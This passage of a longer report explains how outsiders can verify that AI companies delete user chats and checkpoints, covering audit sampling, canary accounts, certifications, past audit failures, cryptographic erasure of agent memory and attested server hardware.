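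There may be no individual entitled to ask for model checkpoints or dangerous files to be deleted. Unlike EXTIA's applicants, who knew they had applied for a job, the public does not know how many checkpoints a developer has saved, so it will not notice when one is kept past its deadline. A privacy regulator may also lack jurisdiction if the file contains no personal data. Users face part of the same problem when a company trains on their conversations after it should have deleted them, because they would find out only if the model repeated something recognisable.

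Insiders are the best hope for exposing deliberate concealment, but exposure is less likely when few of them know. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2% chance per year of revealing it, the secret has about a 64% chance of coming out within a year if 50 people know, and about a 6% chance if three do. One person can copy a checkpoint to a private drive, so very few people may know about the copy. Companies can also lower the 2% with confidentiality agreements or the threat of dismissal, so a verifier can infer more from insiders' silence when the law protects whistleblowers.

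Neglect is harder for insiders to expose than concealment, because there may be no one who knows about it. If the engineer who built a forgotten database left years ago, every current employee could honestly tell a regulator that the company deletes everything on time.

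## Auditing deletion inside a company

An auditor with access to a company's systems can find databases that employees have forgotten and search directly for chats that users have deleted. If a chatbot company promises to erase deleted chats from its live systems within 30 days and from its backups within another 30, the audit starts with the company's own description of its systems, then checks that description against the systems themselves.

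### Fixing the scope and checking the data map

The auditor and the company first agree in writing which products, records, systems and dates the audit covers. A narrow scope can make an accurate finding misleading. If the auditor searches only the main chat database and finds no chats that should have been deleted, the company can truthfully announce that it passed a deletion audit while its analytics tables keep every chat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it applied to the whole.

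The auditor then asks for the data map, an inventory of the systems that hold users' data, with an owner and a retention period for each. Like the company's logs, the map omits any system that everyone has forgotten. It can also be wrong because the company misunderstands the rules. The EDPB found that one organisation assumed erasure requests never covered personal data in emails.

To find systems missing from the map, the auditor compares it with storage inventories and bills. If the map accounts for 40 petabytes and the cloud provider charges for 46, the company has to explain the other six. The auditor should get the bill directly from the cloud provider, just as financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm its balance. For disks that the company owns, the auditor can use purchase and disposal records instead.

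Comparing storage totals reveals only large gaps. A million chats of 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes. That is one four-millionth of 40 petabytes, and ordinary differences in compression would hide it. The auditor should therefore match individual databases and storage accounts, including any that staff opened on a company credit card. None of this will reveal a drive that someone bought privately to hide a copy.

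### Sampling deletion requests

A large service may receive millions of deletion requests a month, so the auditor checks a random sample. If a share *p* of requests failed, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The auditor must check 299 requests if 1% failed, and 2,995 if 0.1% failed.

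These numbers hardly depend on how many requests the company received, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. But a low failure rate can still affect many people. If users deleted 10 million chats last month, a sample of 299 with no failures is compatible with nearly 100,000 failed deletions. A sample of 25 with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 11%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. If the search detects only four out of five failures, the auditor needs to check 373 requests instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding at least one failure when 1% of requests fail.

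A more serious problem is that the company usually supplies the list of requests from which the auditor draws the sample, and the sample supports conclusions only about that list. Suppose the company drew up the list from the records of its deletion software, which never registered requests sent by email. Every failure could be among the emailed requests, and the auditor would find none of them even after checking every request on the list.

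The auditor can build a second list of deletion requests from app logs, support tickets and the privacy team's inbox, and look for requests missing from the first. The auditor can also draw random records from storage and check whether their owners had asked for deletion. This can catch requests that never reached the list, but only in systems the auditor knows about.

Random sampling can also miss a fault that affects a small group. If deletion fails only in an old version of the Android app, which sends 0.2% of requests, a sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including any of them. It is better to sample separately from each app, region and method of deletion.

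### Tracing the sample through every system

Once the company deletes a chat from its main database, the auditor may no longer know what text to look for elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to record some details before the deadline, but keeping the full text would create another copy of something the user wanted erased. The auditor could instead keep internal ID numbers and hashes of a few sentences. The auditor could record these for 100,000 pending requests in March and wait until April to choose the 299 to check, so that the company can't take special care over those requests.

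The auditor then searches each system on the corrected map, including replicas, search indexes, safety-review queues and analytics tables. A match is strong evidence that a copy survived. An empty result is weaker evidence of deletion, because the auditor's login may lack permission to read a table. The auditor should first search for a chat that nobody has deleted, to confirm that the search works. Even a working search by account number will miss de-identified chats, and a search by hash will miss edited sentences.

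Some matches have an innocent explanation. One organisation in the EDPB's review moved expired data to a separate system that staff couldn't open, then erased the data a month later. Keeping a chat in such a system breaks the promise only if the extra month goes past the deadline.

Backups need a different test because they are supposed to keep deleted chats for a while. Suppose a user deleted a chat on March 1, and the auditor has the company restore its February 28 backup on an isolated machine on April 10. The chat will reappear, but the company should delete it again before anyone uses the restored system. For that, it needs a list of deletions made since the backup. After April 30, the company should no longer be able to restore that backup.

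The auditor, not the company, should choose which backup to restore. Engineers may repeat the deletions by hand because someone is watching, so the auditor should also examine the logs of a real restoration from the previous year. Restoring a backup recreates many people's deleted chats, so the auditor should stay until the company has destroyed the restored copy.

The auditor next checks the company's suppliers. Payment records are a good way to identify them, because the privacy policy may be out of date. For each supplier, the auditor checks whether the company passed on the sampled deletion requests and how the supplier replied. A log entry shows only that the company sent a request, and a reply shows only that the supplier received it, so the auditor also needs to run the same search on the supplier's systems to check that the data is gone. Many contracts don't allow this, which is worth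 reporting.

The final report should give the sample size, the number of failures, where they occurred, how overdue the records were and which failures a legal hold explained. It should also list the systems that the auditor couldn't search. "No failures in 299 requests" is much more useful than "the company deletes data on time". If the company refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record.

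### Canary accounts

An outsider can make the audit harder to manipulate by opening ordinary accounts and including a distinctive detail in a chat on each, such as a request for help with a letter about a turquoise boiler at 4417 Quillfeather Lane. The outsider deletes the chats, waits for the deletion deadline to pass and only then gives the details to the auditor, who searches for them.

With these accounts, called canary accounts, the auditor knows exactly what the chats contained and when the outsider deleted them, and doesn't have to read or fingerprint any real person's messages. The auditor can also use them to check whether the company's list of deletion requests is complete. If the list omits 5% of requests at random, 59 canary deletions give a 95% chance that at least one will be missing from it.

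The outsider should vary the product, country, device and method of deletion. A fault that affects everyone who deletes a chat through the website will show up in a single canary account that deletes a chat there. If deletion fails at random for 1% of accounts, the earlier arithmetic still applies, and the outsider needs 299 accounts for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

The auditor should leave some of the marked chats undeleted as controls. If the auditor finds marks from the controls in an analytics table but none from the deleted chats, deletion has probably reached that table. If the auditor finds neither, the chats may never have gone there, or the search may not work.

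Each chat should contain several kinds of mark, because software that de-identifies chats might remove the address on Quillfeather Lane but leave the turquoise boiler. A safety score or a short summary may contain neither, so the auditor should also search by the account's internal number. Testing whether a trained model has kept a mark requires different methods.

If someone opens 300 canary accounts on the same day from one network, the company may recognise them and handle them unusually well. Some tests could also break the company's terms of use, especially those that include messages meant to trigger a safety filter. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors" for auditors and researchers acting in good faith. Without such protection, an outside tester should get permission from a senior lawyer at the company who keeps the test secret from the engineers responsible for deletion.

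Canary accounts work well against error and neglect. They do little against deliberate concealment, because the auditor won't search a hidden drive.

### Certificates of deletion

Companies and suppliers often offer a certificate of deletion instead of allowing an inspection. Cambridge Analytica's certificates showed that a signature proves little. A certificate is more useful if it includes facts that others can check, such as a file's hash or a drive's serial number, the systems searched, the method and time of deletion, and any copies the signer kept. It should also name the person who checked the work. Signers also take a greater risk when they lie about specifics than when they falsely state that "all data has been deleted".

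The EDPB considers it good practice to use software that automatically records each deletion as proof. This is better than asking someone to sign a form weeks later. But the record usually shows only that a program ran a delete command in one system. The auditor should pick some of these records at random and search for the data they describe.

### What security certifications test

Few customers see an audit like the one above. Most rely on a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls, meaning the procedures and software it uses to manage risks. An ISO certificate shows that a company's management system meets an international standard.

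| Scheme | What it tests about deletion | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the company has suitable deletion controls on a given date | No test of whether they work over time |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether those controls worked over a period of months, usually by sampling | Covers only the systems and categories in scope |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages the deletion of information it no longer needs | Looks at the management process more than at individual records |
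| ISO 27701 | Whether it manages the retention and disposal of personal data, including temporary files | Same as for ISO 27001 |
| ISO 42001 | Very little, since the standard covers how a company manages AI and has no control devoted to deletion | Easy to mistake for a check on user data |
| Assessment ordered by the FTC | Whether a company's privacy programme works, including deletion if the programme or order covers it | Depth varies greatly between orders |

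SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and most of the criteria on disposing of confidential and personal information are in the last two. The auditor judges disposal against the company's own objectives, so a company that promises to delete flagged chats after two years can keep them for two years and still pass. Many reports leave out the controls of suppliers such as the cloud host.

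An ISO certificate gives even less detail. KPMG's *DeepCloud AG ISO IEC 27001 certificate* (2024), a typical example, covers the "cloud hosting and operation" of a Swiss company's services for three years, with annual audits. It refers to a separate Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted. A company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so, so a customer needs both documents to find out whether deletion was in scope.

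The leading AI companies hold most of these certifications, at least for their business products.

| Company and products | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 27701 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: API, ChatGPT Enterprise | Type II | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: commercial products | Types I and II | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Google: Gemini for Google Cloud | Yes, type not given | Yes | Yes | Yes |
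| xAI: API | Type II | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the company's SOC 2 examination covered both confidentiality and privacy. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists only business, education and government products, not the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certification does cover consumer products, but it is the least relevant to deletion. Anthropic's list also applies only to commercial products.

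Google has certified more of its consumer-facing service. Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) announced ISO 27701 and 42001 certificates for the app on web and mobile, and Google (2025) listed SOC reports in an announcement for Workspace users. Google Cloud lists all the certifications in the table for Gemini for Google Cloud. But Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls* states that the SOC reports and ISO certificates don't cover Antigravity in Gemini Enterprise, one tool within a larger business product, even though the tool's name suggests they would.

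Customers have to ask for the useful details. OpenAI provides its SOC 2 report on request. In *Security*, xAI promises to delete API data automatically after 30 days and offers more information about its certifications to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. xAI also has an entry in a public security registry, but the document there is a questionnaire with yes, no and "not applicable" answers, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI*.

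A customer who gets a full Type II report should look up the tests for retention and disposal to see what the auditor did. "Inspected the retention policy" shows only that a policy exists. A test described as "Selected 25 deletion requests and confirmed that the records were gone" is evidence of deletion, though its strength depends on which systems the auditor searched.

### How audits have failed

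The best-known failure involved Facebook. A 2012 FTC order required the company to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the 2017 assessment, and the US privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained part of it through a freedom-of-information request. PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then, Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users.

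PwC was checking a programme that Facebook had largely defined itself. The programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to a letter among the records EPIC obtained. An assessor can confirm that all 61 controls work and still miss a problem that none of them covers. In a deletion audit, an assessor might similarly confirm that the "delete" button sends a command to the main database but never look for copies elsewhere.

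Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, classed privacy assessments under FTC orders as attestations, which rely on a company's assertions. IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits* reports that Gray urged the FTC to reject "vague and self-selected reporting". According to PogoWasRight's *Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, the law professor Chris Hoofnagle argued that many people in policy wrongly believed the assessments were as rigorous as formal audits.

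PwC's view changed in its next assessment, which it couldn't complete. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC would have concluded the controls were not effective enough. The FTC was investigating Facebook at the time, so the change may reflect outside scrutiny as well as the controls.

Newer FTC orders are stricter and require assessors to do their own testing, sampling and fact-gathering instead of relying on management, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC Now Comes Consent Decree*. This seems to have made a difference at Facebook. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that the first assessment under the order that took effect in 2020 found problems.

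Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too many failures may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They also note that audits in general have a weak record of detecting fraud. A clean report from an ordinary audit is therefore much better evidence that a company hasn't been careless about deletion than that it isn't secretly keeping data.

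Customers can also be wrong to assume that an audit took place. In March 2026, anonymous critics made allegations against Delve, a startup that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. DeepDelver, in *Delve*, claimed that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. The American Bazaar quotes the critics as alleging that Delve fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions for auditors who "rubber stamp reports". The blog DevelopmentCorporate reports their claim that all but one of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text.

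Delve denied generating the reports. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated" and said no sensitive data had leaked, according to Infinity Compliance. DeepDelver had named the AI startup Lovable as a Delve client, but Lovable denied being one. On March 28, a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve later left Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it.

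Identical text is weak evidence of fraud, since SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording. Writing the auditor's conclusions before the audited company supplied any evidence would be far more serious. The allegations matter even to people who use only large AI companies, because those companies share data with smaller suppliers and may rely on the suppliers' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on a flawed certification could be the ones that regulators hold responsible. A careful customer should ask the audit firm directly whether it issued the report and how many records it tested.

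### Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose regular independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The audits would focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The framework would also suit a deletion commitment well, though the proposal doesn't specifically address deletion.

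The proposal has four levels of assurance. At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, the audit lasts months and relies mainly on direct evidence, including internal records and interviews. At level 3, auditors have authority to examine any system over several years. At level 4, the audit is meant to catch deliberate deception, using unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and rewards for whistleblowers.

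For deletion, level 1 would add little to a SOC 2 report. Level 2 could cover the sampling and tracing described above in the systems the auditor selected, and should catch many errors and much neglect. Finding a forgotten database may take level 3, because the auditor has to be free to look in places nobody suggested. Level 4 comes closest to testing for a hidden copy. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI companies and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they estimated that levels 3 and 4 might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

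They also want audit results to expire when a company changes something important. Expiry suits deletion audits because an engineer can create a new analytics table the day after the auditor leaves. Repeating the canary test every month would be a fairly cheap way to notice such changes.

To make auditors more independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client and create a body to inspect the auditors. A 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, already rules out payment that depends on the result, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. But an auditor paid by the company may still soften a report to get the next contract. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead, although evidence on how well these alternatives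 work is limited.

A regulator could also do the audit. California's privacy agency has an audits division and in 2026 announced its first audit of a whole sector, gig-work platforms. Ketch's *What is a privacy tabletop exercise?* argues that the agency's authority extends to how companies receive, process and fulfil privacy requests of every kind. Kayo, Chong and Myers, lawyers at the firm Freshfields, advise businesses to prepare to show that they have working procedures to back up their policies. A regulator can start such an audit without a complaint, so it could find failures that users never notice.

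The main practical objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Large AI companies can afford this, but a startup might not be able to, so a general requirement could keep small firms out of the market. An audit of deletion alone should cost less because it covers only one kind of promise. A small company also has fewer systems to search. It would make sense to scale the requirement to the number of users and the sensitivity of their data.

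Companies also object that auditors could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, especially if the same firm audits their competitors. This is a reasonable concern, but other industries manage it. Companies negotiating a merger, for example, let a separate team examine confidential files in a controlled environment. AI companies could have auditors work on site, on monitored computers, under agreements with penalties for leaks. Users also don't want auditors reading their chats. Search tools can reduce this risk by showing only the number and location of matches and hiding the text unless the auditor needs to investigate.

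Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when it covers an audit's results. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a public version of the assessment that blacked out even the number of documents the assessor reviewed. An AI company could publish the number of deletion requests sampled, the number of failures and the kinds of system searched without helping a competitor or an attacker.

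## Using encryption keys and attested hardware to limit what can be kept

An audit looks for data that a company has kept too long. Companies can also build their systems so that there is less to find. They can encrypt each user's data under a separate key and destroy the key when the data is due for deletion, or process requests on hardware that produces a signed report of the software it is running. Neither method solves the completeness problem, but with either one the verifier has less to check than every disk the company owns.

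### One key per user

In a chatbot, cryptographic erasure could work like this:

1. When someone opens an account, the company generates a random 256-bit key for that person and puts it in a key store, separate from the chats.
2. Before the company writes a message to disk, it encrypts the message with that key. Replicas and backups therefore hold only encrypted text.
3. When the user returns, the company fetches the key and decrypts the chats in memory.
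4. When the user deletes the account, the company destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted chats may stay in old backups for months, but nobody can read them.

Destroying a key is much faster than rewriting backups, which Sun and colleagues had to do. It typically takes a fraction of a second, according to the July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard. The keys also take up little space. A billion 32-byte keys fit in 32 gigabytes.

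Deleting a single chat is harder. The company could give each chat its own key and encrypt, or "wrap", the chat keys under the user's key. If the user deletes a chat on March 1, the company removes that chat's wrapped key from the key store. But the February 28 backup of the key store still contains the wrapped key, and the company can unwrap it with the user's key, which it still needs for the remaining chats. The company therefore has to wrap the remaining chat keys under a new user key and destroy the old one. The old user key may also be in a backup, wrapped under a master key, in which case the company has the same problem with the master key.

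The chain has to end in storage that can be securely erased. *Lethe* (Chou, Conrad-Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that needs only a small, fixed amount of such storage. To delete a record, the system adds a new key structure that opens only the data still in use, then destroys the single key that protected the old structure. A large company could keep the current top key in a few hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. The verifier would then have to account for those devices instead of every backup.

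### When destroying the key is not enough

NIST published the current edition of its sanitization guidelines in September 2025. The July draft said to consider cryptographic erasure when certain conditions are met. The organisation should have encrypted all the data, including virtual copies, before storing it. It should also know where the keys are and be able to destroy every copy of them, along with any keys used to encrypt those keys. The draft ruled the method out if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened.

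In the final edition, Chandramouli and Hibbard expanded the types of key an organisation can use, added guidance on destroying keys and clarified when externally managed keys may be acceptable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the final edition also calls for at least 128-bit security and a detailed record of each erasure, including how the organisation handled keys and errors.

The most obvious way for the method to fail is that a copy of the key survives. Companies back up their keys because losing a key means losing the data. The draft warned against trusting cryptographic erasure on devices with backed-up keys unless the organisation is highly confident about where those copies went. It also cautioned about encryption done purely in software, which often leaves keys in ordinary files.

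In an AI company, though, the more likely failure is probably that the company never encrypted some text under the user's key. An engineer may switch on a debugging log that records prompts in plain text. A search index has to be readable for searches to work, and a safety reviewer's notes may quote a chat. Destroying the user's key has no effect on these copies, on a trained model, or on an analytics table encrypted under a different key.

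An auditor can test the method with canary accounts. After deleting a canary chat and waiting for the deadline, the auditor has the company restore old backups of both the chats and the key store on an isolated machine, then tries to decrypt the chat. If decryption succeeds, the company has not erased the chat. If it fails, the auditor still needs to search the logs and tables for plain-text copies. Good results should greatly reduce the earlier estimate of a 35% chance of systematic failure in backups, but barely change the 60% estimate for derived data.

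### Who holds the key

Many cloud customers never handle an encryption key. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, described storage services that automatically encrypt data with keys the cloud provider creates and manages. This helps protect the data if someone steals a disk, but the provider can decrypt it at any time.

| Who holds the key | Who can end access | What the user or customer still has to trust |
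|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider | That the provider destroyed every copy of the key when it promised to |
| Customer | The customer, without asking the provider | That the provider kept no plain text, and no copy of a key it was allowed to use |
| Third party | The third party, on request or on a fixed date | The same as for customer-held keys, and that the third party follows its instructions |

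Customer-held keys are usually the best choice for a business that can manage them. But a "customer-managed" key may be stored in the cloud provider's key service, with the customer controlling only its settings. The customer should ask whether the provider can export the key, and whether it keeps any copy after the customer revokes access.

Individuals are unlikely to run a key service, so a third party could hold keys for them. It would be safer to split each key into two random shares, one for the provider and one for the third party, with both needed to decrypt the data. Provided that neither party kept the complete key, the data become unreadable once either destroys its share, so the user needs only one of them to be honest.

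That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot. The model has to read the conversation to reply, so someone has to combine the shares or decrypt the text, and software on the provider's machine could save a copy at that moment. Key custody therefore works better for archives than for data in daily use.

Whoever destroys keys also needs to know about legal holds. A third party that follows a fixed schedule could destroy evidence that a court has ordered the provider to preserve.

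### A receipt from a security chip

When a company orders a chip to destroy a key, the chip usually returns a single bit that means success or failure. *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) proposes a protocol that produces more evidence.

The chip first generates a secret number *d* and publishes *D* = *d*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing *D* from *d* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *d* from *D*. For each message, the chip picks a fresh random number *e* and computes *Q* = *e*·*G* and a shared secret *S* = *d*·*Q*. It hashes *S* to get the keys that encrypt and authenticate the message, erases *e*, and returns *Q* with the encrypted text. To read the message later, the chip computes *S* again from *d* and *Q*.

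Destroying *d* doesn't prevent later decryption if the chip secretly provides another way to decrypt messages. A maliciously designed chip could compress the message before encrypting it and use the space saved to store the message key, encrypted so that an intelligence agency could read it. The encrypted message would have the normal length and the chip would still decrypt it correctly, so the user would notice nothing.

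The protocol deals with this through an audit step, in which the user picks an encrypted message and the chip reveals *S* for that message only. The chip also gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the same *d* links *G* to *D* and *Q* to *S* without revealing *d*. The user can then derive the message's keys and check every byte of the encrypted text, while other messages stay secret.

When the user asks for deletion, the chip overwrites *d* and returns a signed receipt containing the word "Delete" and the public value *D*. If *d* ever turns up, anyone can prove that the chip failed to destroy it by multiplying the recovered number by *G*, checking that the result is *D*, and verifying the receipt's signature. The receipt can't prove that the chip did destroy *d*. Hao and colleagues suggest that the chip's supplier should compensate the user if a failure is proved.

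In tests on a smart card with a 5-megahertz processor, the protocol took 0.73 seconds to delete a key and 10.8 seconds to run an audit. Of the audit time, 9.1 seconds were spent on one multiplication that the card had no hardware to speed up. The researchers expected the same program to run several hundred times faster on a commercial security module.

The protocol was designed for a user who owns the chip and distrusts its maker. When an AI company promises to delete data, the company owns the chip and is also the party under suspicion. It could have the chip decrypt everything the day before deletion, save the text and then produce a genuine receipt. Hao and colleagues exclude this case because secret plain-text copies defeat every method based on keys. The receipt is also weaker evidence if someone can break into the chip. That person could extract *d*, order its deletion and then publish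 *d* with the receipt. This would show that the chip was not tamper-resistant, but not that it had failed to delete the key.

Other researchers have used a security chip to document what happened to the data. *IPOD2* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for cloud storage that overwrites the data, measures the operations involved and protects the measurements with the chip. This gives better evidence of how the provider treated one copy, but it still can't detect copies made earlier.

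### Erasing what an AI agent wrote about a message

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often keep a long-term memory. The model writes much of this memory by summarising what users told it. If Alice tells an agent her door code, the code may end up in that evening's summary and in a profile the agent writes a week later. Destroying the encryption key to Alice's original message leaves both the summary and the profile readable.

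Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, propose a system called Linera that makes the key for each memory depend on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. In simplified form:

key of summary = *H*(key of message 1, key of message 2, …, the summary's own secret)

*H* is a one-way function, so the key can't be computed if any input is lost. If Linera destroys the key to message 1, the summary and any profile based on it become unreadable, without anyone having to find those copies first.

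The keys for the original messages come from one master secret at the top of a tree. Hashing the secret with a 0 or a 1 gives the two values below it, and repeating this 32 times leads to one of about four billion values at the bottom, each of which can serve as the key for one message. To forget a message, Linera destroys the values on the path to its key and keeps only the side branches needed to compute the other keys. Each deletion adds at most 32 values of 40 bytes, or 1,280 bytes, to the stored secret.

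To test Linera, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. They had a language model write the agent's memory, asked for the 71 messages to be forgotten, and then played an attacker who had every file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered something about 70 of the secrets. When each item had its own key, the attacker still recovered something about 67, because the model had copied details into its summaries. With Linera, the attacker recovered nothing about any of the secrets.

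Linera also erases memories that don't contain the secret if the secret was in the model's input when it wrote them. If a memory draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, its chance of being erased is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*. With 1% of messages deleted, that is 63% for a memory based on 100 messages and 4% for one based on four. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored the quality of the model's answers, but required running the model again for each affected session.

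Linking each memory to only the messages it most resembled reduced how much was erased, but it missed some connections, and the topics of 13 secrets stayed readable in the session-level test. A company that wants reliable deletion should therefore have its agents write memories from short excerpts and accept the stricter rule, even though it erases more.

Linera protects users from someone who steals the data after a deletion request, as long as the thief never saw the earlier master secret. A company that kept Monday's copy of that secret could still read on Wednesday what a user deleted on Tuesday. Linera also can't help if Alice repeated her door code in another message, or if the code is in the model's weights. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a popular memory program, writes a plain-text copy of a deleted memory into a history table, so they had to keep that history off the disk.

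### How a phone checks a server before sending a request

Encryption keys can't stop a provider from copying a chat while the model processes it, so the verifier also needs evidence about the software that handles the chat. This evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed report that identifies the software it is running.

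Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. A request to one of its original servers, which use Apple's own chips, goes through these steps:

1. Apple computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each software build that the servers may run, and publishes it in a log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
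2. When a server starts, its hardware checks that Apple has signed all the code. Nobody can load other code while the server is running.
3. The server sends the phone a signed report containing its measurements and a public key for encrypting requests. The matching private key never leaves the chip's security processor.
4. The phone checks the server's certificate and looks for the measurements in the public log. If they don't match a listed build, the phone sends nothing.
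5. The phone encrypts the request for a small group of servers that passed the check. The machines that route the request can't read it.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.
7. Whenever the server restarts, it generates a new random key for its data disk and keeps no copy of the old one. Anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

The servers also have no remote login for engineers, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Only the kinds of log that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server. These restrictions address the common problem of engineers recording users' messages while trying to fix a fault.

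Apple also limits its ability to pick out a particular person's requests. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying who sent it. Someone who compromised one server would therefore see only a small share of requests and could not target a particular person's.

Outsiders can inspect the software, including in a simulated server that runs on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has published source code for several important parts, including the program that filters logs, and offers $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. However, Apple promises to publish each build only within 90 days of listing it or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Phones could therefore send requests to a listed build before researchers can examine it.

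### What the signed report proves

If the hardware works as intended, the report proves which code handled the data. Showing that Apple kept no copy takes several further steps.

| Claim | Evidence | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server ran a particular build | The signed report and the server's certificate | The chip's maker and the people who certified the server |
| That build deletes requests | Inspection of the published software | That inspectors didn't miss a bug or hidden function |
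| Nobody read the server's memory | Physical security and tamper protection | The data centre and the chip's defences |
| No copy went elsewhere | Inspection of everything the build can send out | Every service that receives data |

It is easy to overlook that an attestation covers only the attested server. Suppose an agent on that server books a restaurant table for a user with a severe allergy. The published code permits it to send the user's name and allergy to a booking service, which may keep them for years. The attestation would be accurate, but it would not cover the booking service, the chat history on the user's phone, or the AI company's other services.

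Training is another exception. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, argued that Apple's promise to retain nothing could hold if the servers only answered requests, but probably not if they also trained models, because a model's weights retain information from its training data. A verifier should therefore check that permitted builds can't use requests for training.

This is still much stronger evidence than a privacy policy. To keep chats secretly, a company would have to put the code for doing so in a build that researchers can inspect, or defeat the hardware. If a court ordered the company to start keeping requests, the company would have to change the software, and phones wouldn't use the new build until it appeared in the log. Users of an ordinary chatbot might get no warning of a change like this.

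### How other companies' systems compare

Apple's original system requires users to trust Apple for almost everything, because Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the software. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud servers with Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip. Apple does not own or operate these servers (InfoQ, 2026).

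This means trusting more companies, but it also makes some kinds of cheating harder. For components that someone could use to extract user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor should not be able to fake a report alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), both at Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's security goals. However, Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so a verifier should ask for the date each protection took effect.

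Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The service uses Google's Gemini models to handle requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Google says that nobody but the user can see the data, not even Google, according to *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025). The service runs on Google's own AI chips, so Google, much like Apple in 2024, both operates the service that needs checking and makes the hardware used to check it.

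Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. It uses other companies' processors, and its design includes a log of permitted software kept by an outside party. It covers AI features for WhatsApp messages, such as summaries, but not everything a person types to Meta's chatbot.

The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, save conversations so that users can return to them. Anthropic published research in 2025 on running models inside protected hardware, and OpenAI said that November that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' own devices. Neither announcement gives users a way to check what happens to a chat. Both companies' newer business designs give customers control of their stored data, but customer-held keys do not provide attestation. A customer should ask whether its own software can check a signed report before sending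 each prompt, and where to find the list of permitted builds.

### When the hardware fails

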